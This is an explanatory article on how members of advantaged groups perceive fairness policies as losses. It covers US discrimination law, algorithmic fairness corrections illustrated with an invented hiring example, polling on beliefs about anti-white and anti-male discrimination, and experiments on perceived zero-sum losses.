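# Perceived Unfairness to Advantaged Groups and Public Resistance to Fairness Policies

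## What is a fairness policy, and when can it cost the advantaged group something?

Many societies have rules and programmes meant to reduce inequality between groups. They include laws against discrimination, recruitment drives, preferences in hiring or university admission and, more recently, adjustments to the software that helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or medical care. Members of groups that are better off on average, such as white Americans or men, often see these measures as discrimination against themselves, which critics of the measures call reverse discrimination. Social psychologists, political scientists, lawyers and computer scientists have studied this belief and the resistance it may cause, mostly in the United States.

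An *advantaged group* is better off on average in a given setting, though some of its members may not be. A group can be ahead in one setting and behind in another. The term has a narrower meaning in research on algorithms. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) apply it to groups that do better than average on the measure in question, such as the share of people who receive a favourable decision. A *fairness policy* is any rule or action meant to reduce a disparity between groups, from placing an advertisement in a new newspaper to reserving a fixed share of seats.

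### An employer with 100 interviews

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, and has time to interview 100 applicants. An algorithm scores every application and picks the 100 highest scorers, of whom 88 belong to A and 12 to B. That is 11% of A's applicants and 6% of B's, so A is the advantaged group here, although 712 of its applicants don't get an interview.

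The employer decides that both groups should have the same rate of success. If it still holds 100 interviews, equal rates mean 10% each, or 80 people from A and 20 from B. A gets eight fewer interviews than before, which is an *absolute loss* because the policy leaves the group with less than it had. If the employer adds ten interviews and gives them all to B, A has 88 and B has 22, or 11% each. A keeps all its interviews and loses only its lead in success rate, which is a *relative loss*. The aim is the same in both cases, but the type of loss depends on whether the number of interviews can grow.

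Even the relative loss depends on the baseline. If the employer had added ten interviews and filled them by score, like the others, A could have expected about nine of them. An applicant from A who compares the new policy with last year's sees no loss, while one who compares it with this alternative sees a loss of about nine interviews. Both comparisons are reasonable, so two people can agree on the numbers and still disagree about whether the policy makes A worse off.

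The employer could also equalise the rates in a way that helps nobody, by interviewing 48 people from A and the same 12 from B (6% of each) and leaving 40 slots empty. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this "levelling down". They argue that many standard methods for making algorithms fair do some of it in practice, because the methods reward a smaller gap regardless of how it shrank. They object to losses for the advantaged group that benefit nobody else. This objection does not apply to the eight places A loses when the employer still interviews 100 people, because those places go to members of B.

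### Different treatment and different results

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US federal statute against discrimination at work, covers two forms of discrimination, and much of the dispute over fairness policies comes from the conflict between them. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of their group membership. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral rule harms one group disproportionately, which the National Law Review explains can be unlawful without proof of intent. If the invented algorithm has no information about who belongs to A or B, and nobody built it to hold B back, it involves no disparate treatment, but its figures of 11% and 6% may still amount to disparate impact.

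The Supreme Court established disparate-impact liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required workers to have a high-school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and had no significant relation to job performance. Congress wrote this form of liability into Title VII in 1991. A complainant cannot win by pointing to a disparity alone and must first identify a particular practice that causes it. The employer can respond by showing that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the complainant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that would do less harm.

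The four-fifths rule is the customary test of whether a gap is large enough to investigate. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes it as the disadvantaged group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, with any result below 0.80 failing. The invented employer fails, since 6% divided by 11% is about 0.55. It would pass with 17 interviews for B and 83 for A, although the two groups' rates would still be well short of equal.

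Computer scientists have borrowed the legal terms but changed their meanings. According to *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019), machine learning papers often use "disparate treatment" for any use of group membership in a decision, whereas a court looks for discriminatory intent. They use "disparate impact" for any difference in outcomes, which is only the first step in a disparate impact case in court. So a programmer and a lawyer may disagree about whether the same software discriminates.

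*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes that remedying disparate impact may require disparate treatment, and that eliminating both is usually impossible. The standard example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled that the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable, and that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was itself disparate treatment. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court held that majority-group members who allege disparate treatment face no heavier burden of proof than anyone else.

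The federal government went further in June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race. In December the commission approved a final rule rescinding its decades-old guidelines on selection procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule, as SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reported. Title VII itself has not changed, and the National Law Review noted in July 2026 that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims, whatever guidance the commission withdraws.

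### From outreach to reserved places

Fairness policies range from measures that leave the selection unchanged to measures that set its result in advance. Even the mild ones can, as a matter of arithmetic, leave the advantaged group worse off.

Outreach is one of the milder policies. Suppose the employer advertises where more members of B will see the job, and B's applications rise from 200 to 300 with the same spread of scores as before. At the old pass mark, 106 people would qualify for 100 interviews, so the mark has to rise a little, leaving roughly 83 interviews for A and 17 for B. A loses about five places to the added competition, even though the algorithm scores every applicant by the same rule. B's success rate falls slightly, to just under 6%. Outreach changes who applies, but it does not correct a scoring method that works against one group.

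A tie-break uses group membership only to choose between applicants with equal scores. Suppose eight applicants, four from each group, tie for the last four interviews. A lottery would on average give two interviews to each group. A rule that settles ties in B's favour gives all four to B, for a final count of 86 and 14. Nobody who scored above the tie is affected, and the four applicants from A who miss out were no better qualified than the four from B who get interviews.

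Stronger preferences apply even when candidates are not tied. The employer might add points to B's scores, so that some members of B overtake applicants from A who scored higher, or it might reserve 20 of the 100 interviews for B. Reserving 20 places gives the same result as equal rates here because B makes up a fifth of the applicants. But if B's applications fell to 100 the next year, 20 reserved places would give B a success rate of 20%, while an equal-rates rule would adjust B's number of places to the smaller pool.

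Many of these policies are known as affirmative action. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, describe affirmative action as policies that raise the participation of disadvantaged groups, for instance by making group membership a criterion of selection. American employers had federal guidelines on voluntary programmes of this kind from 1979, and could defend themselves against a discrimination claim by showing that they had followed the guidelines in good faith. The EEOC rescinded the guidelines with effect from 6 July 2026, which also removed the defence, as Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warned employers.

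### Why scores differ, and three ways to correct them

A typical scoring algorithm learns from records of past applicants and an outcome for each, such as a supervisor's rating. It identifies which features of an application went with a good outcome and scores new applicants by those features. A cut-off then turns the scores into decisions. The algorithm can produce a gap between groups even if it has no data on group membership.

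Sometimes the gap reflects a real difference in what the employer wants to predict, perhaps because one group had worse schooling. It can also arise because the recorded outcome is a poor stand-in for what matters, or because a feature means different things for different people. These explanations are hard to tell apart. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites a much-studied dataset on American defendants in which 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were arrested again. The difference may come from behaviour, from where the police patrol, or from both, and researchers cannot tell which from the data alone.

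**Repairing a faulty input.** Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show how extra information can make a risk score worse. Suppose two people have identical arrest records, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. It takes fewer offences to build up a given record there, so that person has probably offended less, if neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime. A model trained to predict *arrests* will still rate that person as higher risk. This is correct for arrests, since another arrest is more likely, but wrong if the score is read as a prediction of crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, leaving out a feature improves prediction of the true outcome (crime) when, given everything else in the model, the feature is associated with the true outcome and its proxy (arrests)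 in opposite directions.

The invented employer's algorithm may have a fault of this sort. For example, it might give points for unpaid internships, which members of A could more often afford and which have no bearing on the work. Without those points, the top 100 might consist of 84 people from A and 16 from B. A would lose four places even though no rule mentions B, and the people who drop out would be those who had ranked above better candidates because of the internship points. The selection rates would still differ, at 10.5% for A and 8% for B, and their ratio of 0.76 would still fail the four-fifths rule.

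The best-known real case is an algorithm that selected American patients for extra care. It measured medical need by the cost of past treatment, and Black patients had cost less, most likely because they had less access to care. According to the summary in *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the bias would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They examined one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, so the size of the shift may not carry over elsewhere. If the number of places is fixed, such a correction moves help away from white patients even though it gives Black patients no preference.

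A repair of this sort does not, on its face, treat anyone differently because of group. The Office of Legal Counsel nevertheless takes the view that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that reading, an employer could presumably drop the internship points to find better staff, but not to interview more members of B. The opinion is advice to the executive branch, and courts may disagree with it.

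The employer can instead **equalise rates** between the groups. Equal *selection* rates give the 80 and 20 of the first example. This requirement can leave members of every group worse off, as *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) illustrates with diabetes screening. If doctors screen everyone whose risk exceeds 1.5%, they screen about 85% of people overall, but different shares of each racial group, because risk differs between the groups. To equalise the shares, they would have to screen some low-risk people in one group for little benefit and pass over some people in another whose risk is above 1.5%. Interviews differ from screening because whoever gets one is glad of it, but equal rates can still leave an employer with weaker candidates if the scores were sound to begin with.

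Requiring equal *error* rates is one answer to this worry. A common version, called equality of opportunity, considers only people who would do the job well and asks that the same share of them be chosen from each group. Suppose 170 applicants from A and 30 from B are capable of the job and, for simplicity, that everyone the algorithm picks is among them. It picks 88 of A's 170, or 52%, and 12 of B's 30, or 40%. Choosing 85 and 15 instead would bring both to 50%, and A would lose three places. Equal selection rates would favor B by this standard, with 47% of A's capable applicants chosen and 67% of B's. The two standards cannot both hold here because the groups differ in the share who are capable, so the employer has to choose between them. The employer also has to know who is capable, which is difficult because it never sees how the applicants it rejected would have done.

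Setting **different thresholds** for each group is the most direct way to reach either kind of equal rate. If the original pass mark was 70 for everyone, the employer might raise it to 71 for A and lower it to 66 for B to bring the counts to 80 and 20. With only 100 interview places, lowering B's mark means raising A's, unless the employer holds more interviews. An applicant from A who scores 70 now misses out while one from B who scores 67 gets an interview, and this is the sort of comparison people have in mind when they speak of reverse discrimination.

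A lower threshold for group B may correct an error in the score rather than favour the group. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) argues that separate thresholds can be equivalent to correcting the score and then applying one threshold to everyone. If members of B who score 66 do the job as well as members of A who score 71, the score underrated B, and separate thresholds correct for that. If they do worse, the lower threshold is preferential treatment. The software looks the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires evidence about later performance.

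To avoid using group membership openly, some designers use it to train the model but withhold it from the model when scoring applicants. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017) compares such indirect methods with openly setting a separate cut-off for each group and, legal considerations aside, favors the separate cut-offs. They keep the order of applicants within each group, harm no member of the disadvantaged group, and lose as little accuracy as possible for a given gain in representation. They are also easier to understand, which may be a political disadvantage because an applicant can see exactly what a cut-off did.

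| Correction | From A | From B | Change for A | Does group membership enter the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 (11%) | 12 (6%) | – | No |
| Remove the faulty input | 84 (10.5%) | 16 (8%) | 4 places fewer | No |
| Equal shares of capable applicants | 85 (10.6%) | 15 (7.5%) | 3 places fewer | Yes, with separate cut-offs |
| Equal selection rates, 100 interviews | 80 (10%) | 20 (10%) | 8 places fewer | Yes, with separate cut-offs |
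| Equal selection rates, 110 interviews | 88 (11%) | 22 (11%) | Loses only its lead | Yes, the extra places go to B |

In these invented figures, A loses more places under the repair, which favours nobody, than under equal shares of capable applicants, even though the latter would use separate cut-offs. With other figures, the order could be reversed. The size of a loss is separate from the use of group membership, and a person may object to either one without objecting to the other.

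Lima and colleagues use the term *affirmative algorithm* for a system that explicitly gives priority to members of historically marginalised groups. A *group-independent algorithm* gives similar individuals the same chance whatever their group. Lima and colleagues call group-independent algorithms "fair", but anyone who thinks affirmative algorithms are fairer would dispute that label.

### Loss, perceived loss and injustice

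Once people agree on a baseline, they can count the losses a policy causes, but the losses people perceive may not match that count. When the employer moves to 80 and 20, it turns away 720 applicants from A. Only eight of them would have had an interview under the old rule. The other 712 would have been rejected anyway, but none of the 720 can easily tell whether the policy caused their rejection, and any of them may suspect that it did. People can also perceive a loss when there is none, which experiments have tried to show using policies that take nothing from the advantaged group.

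Whether a loss is unjust is a moral question, which can't be settled by counting who loses or measuring who feels wronged. The four applicants who lose their places when the employer removes the internship points have suffered a real loss, but few people would say they had a right to those places. A person with a score of 70 who is passed over for someone with 67 has a more serious complaint, though how serious depends on whether the scores meant the same thing for both groups and on what, if anything, group B is owed for past treatment. Lay people seem to reason in a similar way. Tong and colleagues asked 85 people, recruited largely through university and data-science networks, to rate hypothetical cancer-detection systems for two racial groups. Participants preferred equal accuracy when they saw no underlying difference between the groups, but when they saw one, they often rated a system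 that preserved it as fairer. The sample is small and unusually technical, and patients don't compete with each other for accurate cancer detection. When places are at stake and the algorithm openly favours one group, opinion divides by politics or race, largely over who counts as marginalised.

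## How common is the belief that advantaged groups now face discrimination?

Between 18% and 55% of white Americans say that white people face discrimination, depending on how pollsters word the question and when they ask it. Republicans are far more likely than Democrats to say this. They are also more likely to say that men face discrimination, though the gap is smaller. Opinion polls measure these beliefs but cannot show how often employers, universities and others actually treat white people or men worse.

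### Ratings of bias since the 1950s

Much of the research builds on Norton and Sommers (2011), *Whites See Racism as a Zero-Sum Game That They Are Now Losing*. They asked 208 Black and 209 white Americans to rate, on a 10-point scale, how much bias Black people and white people had each faced in every decade from the 1950s to the 2000s. White respondents thought that bias against Black people had fallen and bias against white people had risen. In their ratings, decreases in bias against Black people were associated with increases in bias against white people. Black respondents' ratings showed no such association.

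By the 2000s, white respondents' average rating of bias against white people had overtaken their rating of bias against Black people and was more than a point higher. Norton and Sommers concluded that white Americans had come to see anti-white bias as the bigger problem for society. Few respondents thought anti-white bias was extreme, however. For the 2000s, 11% of white respondents (about 23 of 209) gave it the maximum rating of 10, and 2% (about 4) gave that rating to anti-Black bias.

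The study's title refers to a *zero-sum belief*, the belief that one group's gain must be another group's loss. The ratings are consistent with that belief, but also with a less sweeping one. A respondent might think that civil rights laws reduced discrimination against Black people and that some universities later began to prefer Black applicants to white ones. That respondent would rate anti-Black bias as falling and anti-white bias as rising, without believing that every gain for Black people is a loss for white people. Researchers have to ask about zero-sum thinking directly to tell the two views apart.

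The study also can't show how opinion changed over time, because each person rated all six decades in one sitting. It recorded what Americans around 2010 believed about the past, including decades that many of them were too young to remember.

About ten years later, Rasmussen and colleagues collected new ratings and compared white respondents by political ideology in *White (but Not Black) Americans Continue to See Racism as a Zero-Sum Game* (2022). Among white liberals, moderates and conservatives, lower ratings of bias against Black people were associated with higher ratings of bias against white people. Black respondents again showed no such association. White liberals thought Black people now faced much more bias than white people, white moderates thought Black people faced slightly more, and white conservatives thought white people faced more.

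This result considerably narrows the claim in the 2011 title, since only the conservatives saw their own group as losing. It also separates seeing racism as zero-sum from believing that white people are losing, two ideas that the first study had combined. For example, a white liberal might rate anti-Black bias as falling from 10 in the 1950s to 7 today, and anti-white bias as rising from 1 to 2. These hypothetical ratings move in opposite directions, as a zero-sum view would predict, but this person wouldn't think that white people were now the main victims of racism. So a finding that white people of all political views see racism as zero-sum doesn't show that they all feel wronged.

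### The divide between the parties

Rasmussen and colleagues compared ideological groups at one point in time, so their results can't show whether conservatives had become more convinced that their group was losing or liberals had become less so. Polls that repeat the same question suggest that most of the change was among people on the left and in the centre.

The Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI), a polling organisation, asks Americans whether discrimination against white Americans "has become as big a problem" as discrimination against Black Americans and other minorities. PRRI's *Trump's Unprecedented Actions Deepen Asymmetric Divides* (2025) reports that 39% of adults agreed in the most recent wave, from August and September 2025, down from 47% in 2012. Over the same period, agreement fell from 33% to 18% among Democrats and from 46% to 32% among independents. Among Republicans,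 66% agreed in 2025, compared with about six in ten in 2011 according to the journalist Harwood (2025), so their agreement has held steady or risen slightly.

The gap between the parties therefore grew from roughly 27 points at the start of the series to 48 points by 2025, mostly because fewer Democrats agreed. The shift among Democrats began before PRRI's series did. FiveThirtyEight's *How White Victimhood Fuels Republican Politics* reports that the share of Democrats who see at least "some" discrimination against white people has fallen steadily since about 2000, both in PRRI's data and in polls from the Roper archive. In PRRI's series, the belief has become less common overall and more closely tied to one party, although commentary often describes it as spreading.

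Agreement in PRRI's survey varied by race as well as party. 47% of white Americans agreed, compared with 32% of Hispanic Americans and 19% of Black Americans. White Christians were especially likely to agree: 63% of white evangelical Protestants, 53% of white Catholics and 53% of other white Protestants, compared with only 24% of people with no religion.

PRRI asked the same question about discrimination against Christians, who are also an advantaged group in the sense that they are a majority in the United States. The racial gap almost disappeared, with 39% of white, 37% of Black and 36% of Hispanic Americans agreeing. Among Black Protestants, 44% saw discrimination against Christians as this serious, but only 23% said the same about white people. People seem more likely to see discrimination against a large group when they belong to it. But the party gap remained, with 62% of Republicans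 and 20% of Democrats agreeing about Christians, so group membership is only part of the explanation.

*How Much Discrimination Do Americans Say Groups Face in the U.S.?* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports an April 2025 poll of 3,589 adults. In the poll, 55% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats, including independents who lean towards each party, said that white people face "a lot of" or "some" discrimination. Nearly the same share of Republicans (54%) said this of Black people, compared with 94% of Democrats. Among white Republicans, 62% saw discrimination against white people and 53% saw it against Hispanic people. Only 39% of Hispanic Republicans and 35% of Asian Republicans saw discrimination against white people, though each of these two figures comes from fewer than 100 respondents.

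The Republican figure had dropped by 11 points in a year, from 66% in 2024. The share of Republicans who saw discrimination against Black, Hispanic and Asian people also fell, from 66% for each group to 54%, 54% and 51% respectively. Under a strict zero-sum view, these shares should have risen as the first one fell. Democrats' views barely changed.

Pew Research Center did not test why. One possibility is that Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025 and his administration's early moves against diversity programmes reassured Republicans that the country was treating people like them better. Such feelings can change quickly with the party in power. The share of Republicans who told PRRI that things had changed so much that they often felt like "a stranger in my own country" fell from 65% in 2022 to 30% in 2025, while the share of Democrats rose from 42% to 59%. Yet Republican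 agreement on discrimination against white people was still 66% in the same 2025 survey, which suggests that this belief depends less on who is president.

The newest figures come from YouGov's *People and Parties* (2026), which asked 2,207 adult citizens in April 2026 about problems within each party. About a third (34%) called "anti-white bias" a major problem among members of the Democratic Party, and another 20% called it a minor one. For the Republican Party, the figures were 20% and 17%. The question was about party members' attitudes, so it does not measure how many people think white Americans face discrimination in society. Some respondents also seem to have used the list to express a general dislike of a party, as 30% called white supremacy a major problem among Democrats and 24% said the same of communism among Republicans. The 34% may therefore overstate how many people were thinking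 of anti-white bias in particular.

### "Some", "as big a problem" and "it happened to me"

Polls taken within a few months of each other in 2025 produced very different figures for white Americans, largely because they asked different things.

| Poll | What respondents said | White adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR, Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and Harvard, 2017 | Discrimination against white people exists | 55% | – | – |
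| Pew Research Center, April 2025 | White people face "a lot of" or "some" discrimination | 45% | 55% | 21% |
| PRRI, August–September 2025 | Discrimination against white people is as big a problem as discrimination against minorities | 47% | 66% | 18% |
| AP-NORC, July 2025 | White people face "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of discrimination | 18% | – | – |
| Pew Research Center, 2016 | They have encountered racial discrimination themselves | 30% | – | – |

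The highest figure for white adults comes from the question that is easiest to agree with, which asks whether discrimination against white people exists. A respondent can say yes while believing that it happens only sometimes and that Black Americans face far more of it.

Far fewer people say that advantaged groups face discrimination when pollsters ask about a substantial amount of it. AP-NORC's *The public is skeptical about the effectiveness of DEI initiatives* (2025) reports a survey of 1,437 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About one in ten said that white people face "quite a bit" or "a great deal" of discrimination, including 18% of white respondents and 6% of Black respondents. By comparison, 39% of white respondents said the same of Black people. White respondents were thus about twice as likely to see substantial discrimination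 against Black people as against their own group, which is the reverse of what Norton and Sommers found for the 2000s. Norton and Sommers used average ratings, which are not strictly comparable with the poll's percentages, but the poll is another reason not to assume that the crossover they reported in 2011 describes white opinion today.

In an earlier Pew survey of 12,055 adults, cited in *Online Racial Discrimination and College Student Mental Health*, 14% said that white people face "a lot" of discrimination, a result similar to AP-NORC's. Most people who see discrimination against white people seem to think there is some, but not a lot.

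PRRI's question is harder to interpret because it is a comparison. It seems harder to agree with than Pew's, yet more Republicans agreed with it (66%, against 55%). This may be partly because people can consider two problems equally big when they think both are small. In Pew's survey, 46% of Republicans did not say that Black people face even "some" discrimination. Someone who thinks discrimination is now rare for every race could truthfully agree with PRRI's statement, and would be counted with those who think white people face severe discrimination. PRRI's figure therefore measures how many people reject the idea that minorities have it worse, not how many think white people face a serious problem.

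People also disagree about what "discrimination" and "racism" mean. *Race and other sociodemographic categories are differentially linked to multiple dimensions*, a study of discrimination and health, points out that under a widespread understanding of racism in the United States, white Americans cannot be the targets of systematic racism because they are the dominant group. A respondent who understands "discrimination" this way may answer no while believing that a particular employer rejected a white applicant because of race. Another respondent, who counts any unequal treatment, will answer yes because of the same case. Different definitions may therefore explain some of the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but these polls can't show how much.

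Fewer white people report discrimination against themselves than against their group. The same health study cites a 2016 Pew poll in which 30% of white respondents said they had encountered racial discrimination, and only 2% said it happened regularly. A year later, in the poll by NPR and its partners, 55% said discrimination against white people existed.

Psychologists have found that members of disadvantaged groups also tend to report more discrimination against their group than against themselves, so this difference does not prove that white Americans exaggerate. One reason for the pattern is that a single well-known case can convince millions of people that discrimination exists, although it happened to only one of them. Personal reports are also an unreliable count, because rejected applicants, like those in the interview example, can rarely tell whether a policy caused their rejection.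 Some will suspect discrimination that did not occur, and others will not notice when it did.

The gap suggests that many white Americans who believe their group faces discrimination got that view from sources other than their own experience, such as news reports, politicians or stories from people they know. It also means the belief can spread or fade without any change in how employers and universities behave.

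### Discrimination against men

Far fewer Americans see discrimination against men than against women. In Pew Research Center's April 2025 survey, 34% said men face at least some discrimination, while 64% said women do. Among Republicans, 42% said men face discrimination, compared with 27% of Democrats. That 15-point gap is less than half the 34-point party gap on discrimination against white people.

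Republican men were the most likely to see discrimination against men. Among them 51% did, compared with 31% of Republican women, 28% of Democratic men and 26% of Democratic women. They were also the only one of these four groups in which more people saw discrimination against men than against women, by 51% to 38%. Belonging to the advantaged group therefore made a 20-point difference among Republicans but only a 2-point difference among Democrats. This resembles the result for race, where white conservatives thought their group was losing and white liberals did not.

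PRRI came closer to asking about zero-sum belief, and 75% of Americans rejected the idea that women's gains in recent years have come at the expense of men. In the same survey, 42% agreed that young men are struggling more than young women to find their place in society (48% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats). A good number of Americans therefore seem to think that young men are struggling but don't blame women's progress for it.

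Concern about men's prospects is also much less partisan than the belief that white people face discrimination. The partisan gap was 11 points on young men, compared with 48 points on PRRI's question about white Americans. A poll only on whether men are struggling would therefore be a poor guide to how many people think society discriminates against men. YouGov's question about bias within the parties gave almost the same results for men as for white people. 30% of respondents said "anti-men bias" was a major problem among Democrats, and 19% said it was among Republicans. Like the answers on anti-white bias, these may partly reflect respondents' dislike of a party.

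### White South Africans

White South Africans are a useful comparison because they are much better off than Black South Africans on average but make up less than a tenth of the population. *We cannot empathize with what we do not recognize* asked just under 200 of them about racism today and during apartheid, the system of legal segregation that ended in the early 1990s. It asked separately about structural racism, which works through laws and institutions, and interpersonal racism, which occurs between individuals. Higher numbers mean participants thought racism had a greater effect.

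| Average rating by white participants | Structural racism | Interpersonal racism |
|---|---|---|
| Against Black people, during apartheid | 79 | 75 |
| Against Black people, today | 38 | 47 |
| Against white people, today | 75 | 74 |

Participants agreed that apartheid had severely harmed Black people and thought that racism against Black people had since declined a great deal. But they rated racism against white people today far above racism against Black people today, and nearly as high as the racism Black people had faced under apartheid. The gap between the two present-day ratings was about 38 points for structural racism and 28 for interpersonal racism. The structural gap was wider because participants thought that laws and institutions now harm Black people less than individuals do, whereas they rated the two forms of racism against white people about equally.

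Individual answers varied widely around these averages. The standard deviation, which measures this spread, was about 28 points for structural racism against white people, so some participants must have given ratings well below 75. The sample is also too small to establish how common the view is among white South Africans as a whole.

Even so, the study makes it unlikely that the belief is limited to the United States or to majority groups. White South Africans lost control of the government in 1994, and the country's laws now openly use race as a criterion in employment and public contracts. The ratings of participants who thought that institutions disfavour white people may combine an accurate observation that these laws exist with a much more doubtful judgement that the laws' effect approaches that of apartheid.

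## Do advantaged people see losses where a policy imposes none?

Advantaged people do, on average, see losses where a policy imposes none, at least in experiments. The loss they report is usually small, and it almost disappears when they read that anyone in their group can still get the resource in question. Experiments can show whether such a belief is mistaken, which polls can't, because an experimenter can invent a policy, fix its effects in advance and ask people what those effects are.

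Brown, Jacoby-Senghor and Raymundo (2022), in *If you rise, I fall*, ran eight experiments of this kind, each with 387 to 594 Americans, and surveyed California voters about a real ballot measure. They conclude that members of advantaged groups mistake a smaller lead over another group, which is a relative loss, for an absolute loss. Brown told the news organisation CalMatters (2022) that this happens because people are "really cued into relative advantages".

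### A proposal to lend more to Latino homebuyers

In study 1a, the first experiment, 594 white Americans each read three of six short scenarios. The scenarios described real gaps in mortgage lending, pay, start-up funding, university admission and the employment of disabled people and former prisoners. Participants saw only scenarios in which they belonged to the advantaged group, so only men read about the gender pay gap.

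In the mortgage scenario, for example, participants read that in 2018 white homebuyers received about $386.4 billion in loans from banks and Latino homebuyers about $12.6 billion. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant one of three proposals. Under the equality policy, several banks would lend $7.3 billion more to Latino homebuyers without changing the total for white homebuyers. Under the inequality policy, the banks would lend $7.3 billion less to Latino homebuyers, again without changing the total for white homebuyers. Under the status quo, lending to both groups would stay the same.

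Participants rated how the proposal would affect white homebuyers' chances of getting a mortgage from these banks, on a scale from -3 (greatly harm) to +3 (greatly improve), with 0 meaning no effect. White homebuyers would receive the same total in all three cases, so Brown and colleagues counted 0 as the correct answer. Across all scenarios, the average rating was -0.50 for the equality policy, +0.25 for the status quo and +0.47 for the inequality policy.

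Even the relative loss in the mortgage scenario is slight. The extra $7.3 billion would raise Latino homebuyers' share of the two groups' combined loans from about 3% to about 5%.

The rating of +0.25 for the status quo is odd, since a proposal to change nothing can't improve anyone's chances compared with last year. Some participants may have compared it with what the banks might otherwise have done about the gap, which is a reasonable baseline but not the one the researchers intended. Others may have used the scale to express approval. Because 0 did not reliably mean "no effect", the differences between the three proposals are more informative than any single average. The equality policy scored 0.75 points below the status quo, a difference that is hard to explain by how people used the scale.

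The question was also ambiguous, because "chances" could mean white buyers' chances relative to Latino buyers', which would indeed get worse. In Study 1b, 399 white participants therefore compared white homebuyers' chances with what they had been in the past. The study also replaced sums of money with numbers of people, such as homeowners, in case participants expected extra lending to reduce what a loan could buy. Ratings still averaged -0.35 for the equality policy and +0.72 for the inequality policy.

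### Shared benefits and unlimited loans

Studies 2 to 5, each with just under 400 white participants, used the same basic design but changed the description to remove other reasons for expecting a loss.

| Study | What the description added | Equality policy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Nothing (basic version) | -0.50 | +0.25 for the status quo, +0.47 for the inequality policy |
| 1b | A comparison with the group's own past, and people instead of money | -0.35 | +0.72 for the inequality policy |
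| 2 | No justification for the gap | -0.32 | -0.13 when both sides of the gap belonged to the ingroup |
| 3 | Benefits for society as a whole | -0.33 | +0.02 for an inequality policy that harmed society |
| 4 | Limited or unlimited resources | -0.32 | +0.64 for the inequality policy |
| 5 | A loan for anyone who wants one | -0.12 | -1.06 for an equality policy that cost some white applicants a loan |

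Study 2 addressed two possible explanations for the results of the first experiments. Participants may have thought that white homebuyers had earned their lead, or that new white applicants would come forward and the same total would be split among more people. In Study 2, participants, all white men, read about two groups of comparable buyers in one neighbourhood whose loans averaged $273,000 and $249,000, with no available explanation for the gap. A policy would raise the lower average by $24,000 and leave the higher one unchanged. Some participants read that the buyers with smaller loans were Latino, and others read that they were white, like the buyers with larger loans. The average rating was -0.32 when the buyers with smaller loans were Latino and -0.13 when they were white.

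Brown and colleagues conclude from this that people judge such a policy accurately when it closes a gap within their own group. The conclusion depends on a difference of 0.19 points, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046, with the usual threshold at 0.05). If the difference is real, arithmetic alone can't explain the perceived loss, because it was the same in both cases.

In study 3 the banks predicted that lending more to Latino homebuyers would stimulate mortgage investment nationwide and benefit buyers of every race. The correct rating of the policy's effect on white buyers was now above zero, but the average was -0.33. Participants who read about the inequality policy learned that it would reduce investment and harm everyone, yet they rated its effect on white buyers at +0.02, or almost none.

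Study 4 tested whether people were thinking of the banks' budgets. Some read that profits would not grow for years and that the banks would have to reorganise their budgets to fund the loans. Others read that profits were rising so much that the banks could lend to as many people as they wanted. This information made no statistically clear difference, but with only about 100 people for each combination of policy and budget, the study could have missed a fairly large effect. The 95% interval for the information's effect on the gap between the two policies ran from -0.07 to 0.65 points.

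Study 5 gave the strongest assurance that advantaged people would lose nothing, but only in half its scenarios. The other half in effect stated a real loss, because the banks would make a limited number of loans and some white applicants would not get one. Participants who read those scenarios were therefore right to see a loss, and their average rating was -1.06. The remaining participants read that anyone who wanted a mortgage could have one, and their average was -0.12, with a 95% interval from -0.24 to -0.004. The researchers also asked everyone to enter the exact amount by which the policy would change each group's funding. Among participants who had read that loans were unlimited, those who entered the correct amounts still averaged -0.18.

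Brown and colleagues call the misperception "stubbornly persistent", but study 5 suggests that a plain assurance removes most of it. They could answer that unlimited loans are an improvement for white buyers, so even a rating of 0 would have been too pessimistic. That is fair, but the study 5 rating of -0.12 is still much closer to zero than the ratings of -0.32 to -0.50 in the other studies, even allowing for the different samples. It also reflects almost the same opinion as the -0.13 that the researchers treated as accurate in study 2, although the two results fell on different sides of a statistical threshold.

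An average also can't show how many people perceived a loss. If 88 out of 100 people chose "no effect" and 12 chose the next step down, the average would be -0.12. The actual answers in study 5 varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.95, so some participants must have expected a clear loss while others expected no effect or a gain. Results like these support a claim about the average participant but are weak evidence of what most white Americans believe.

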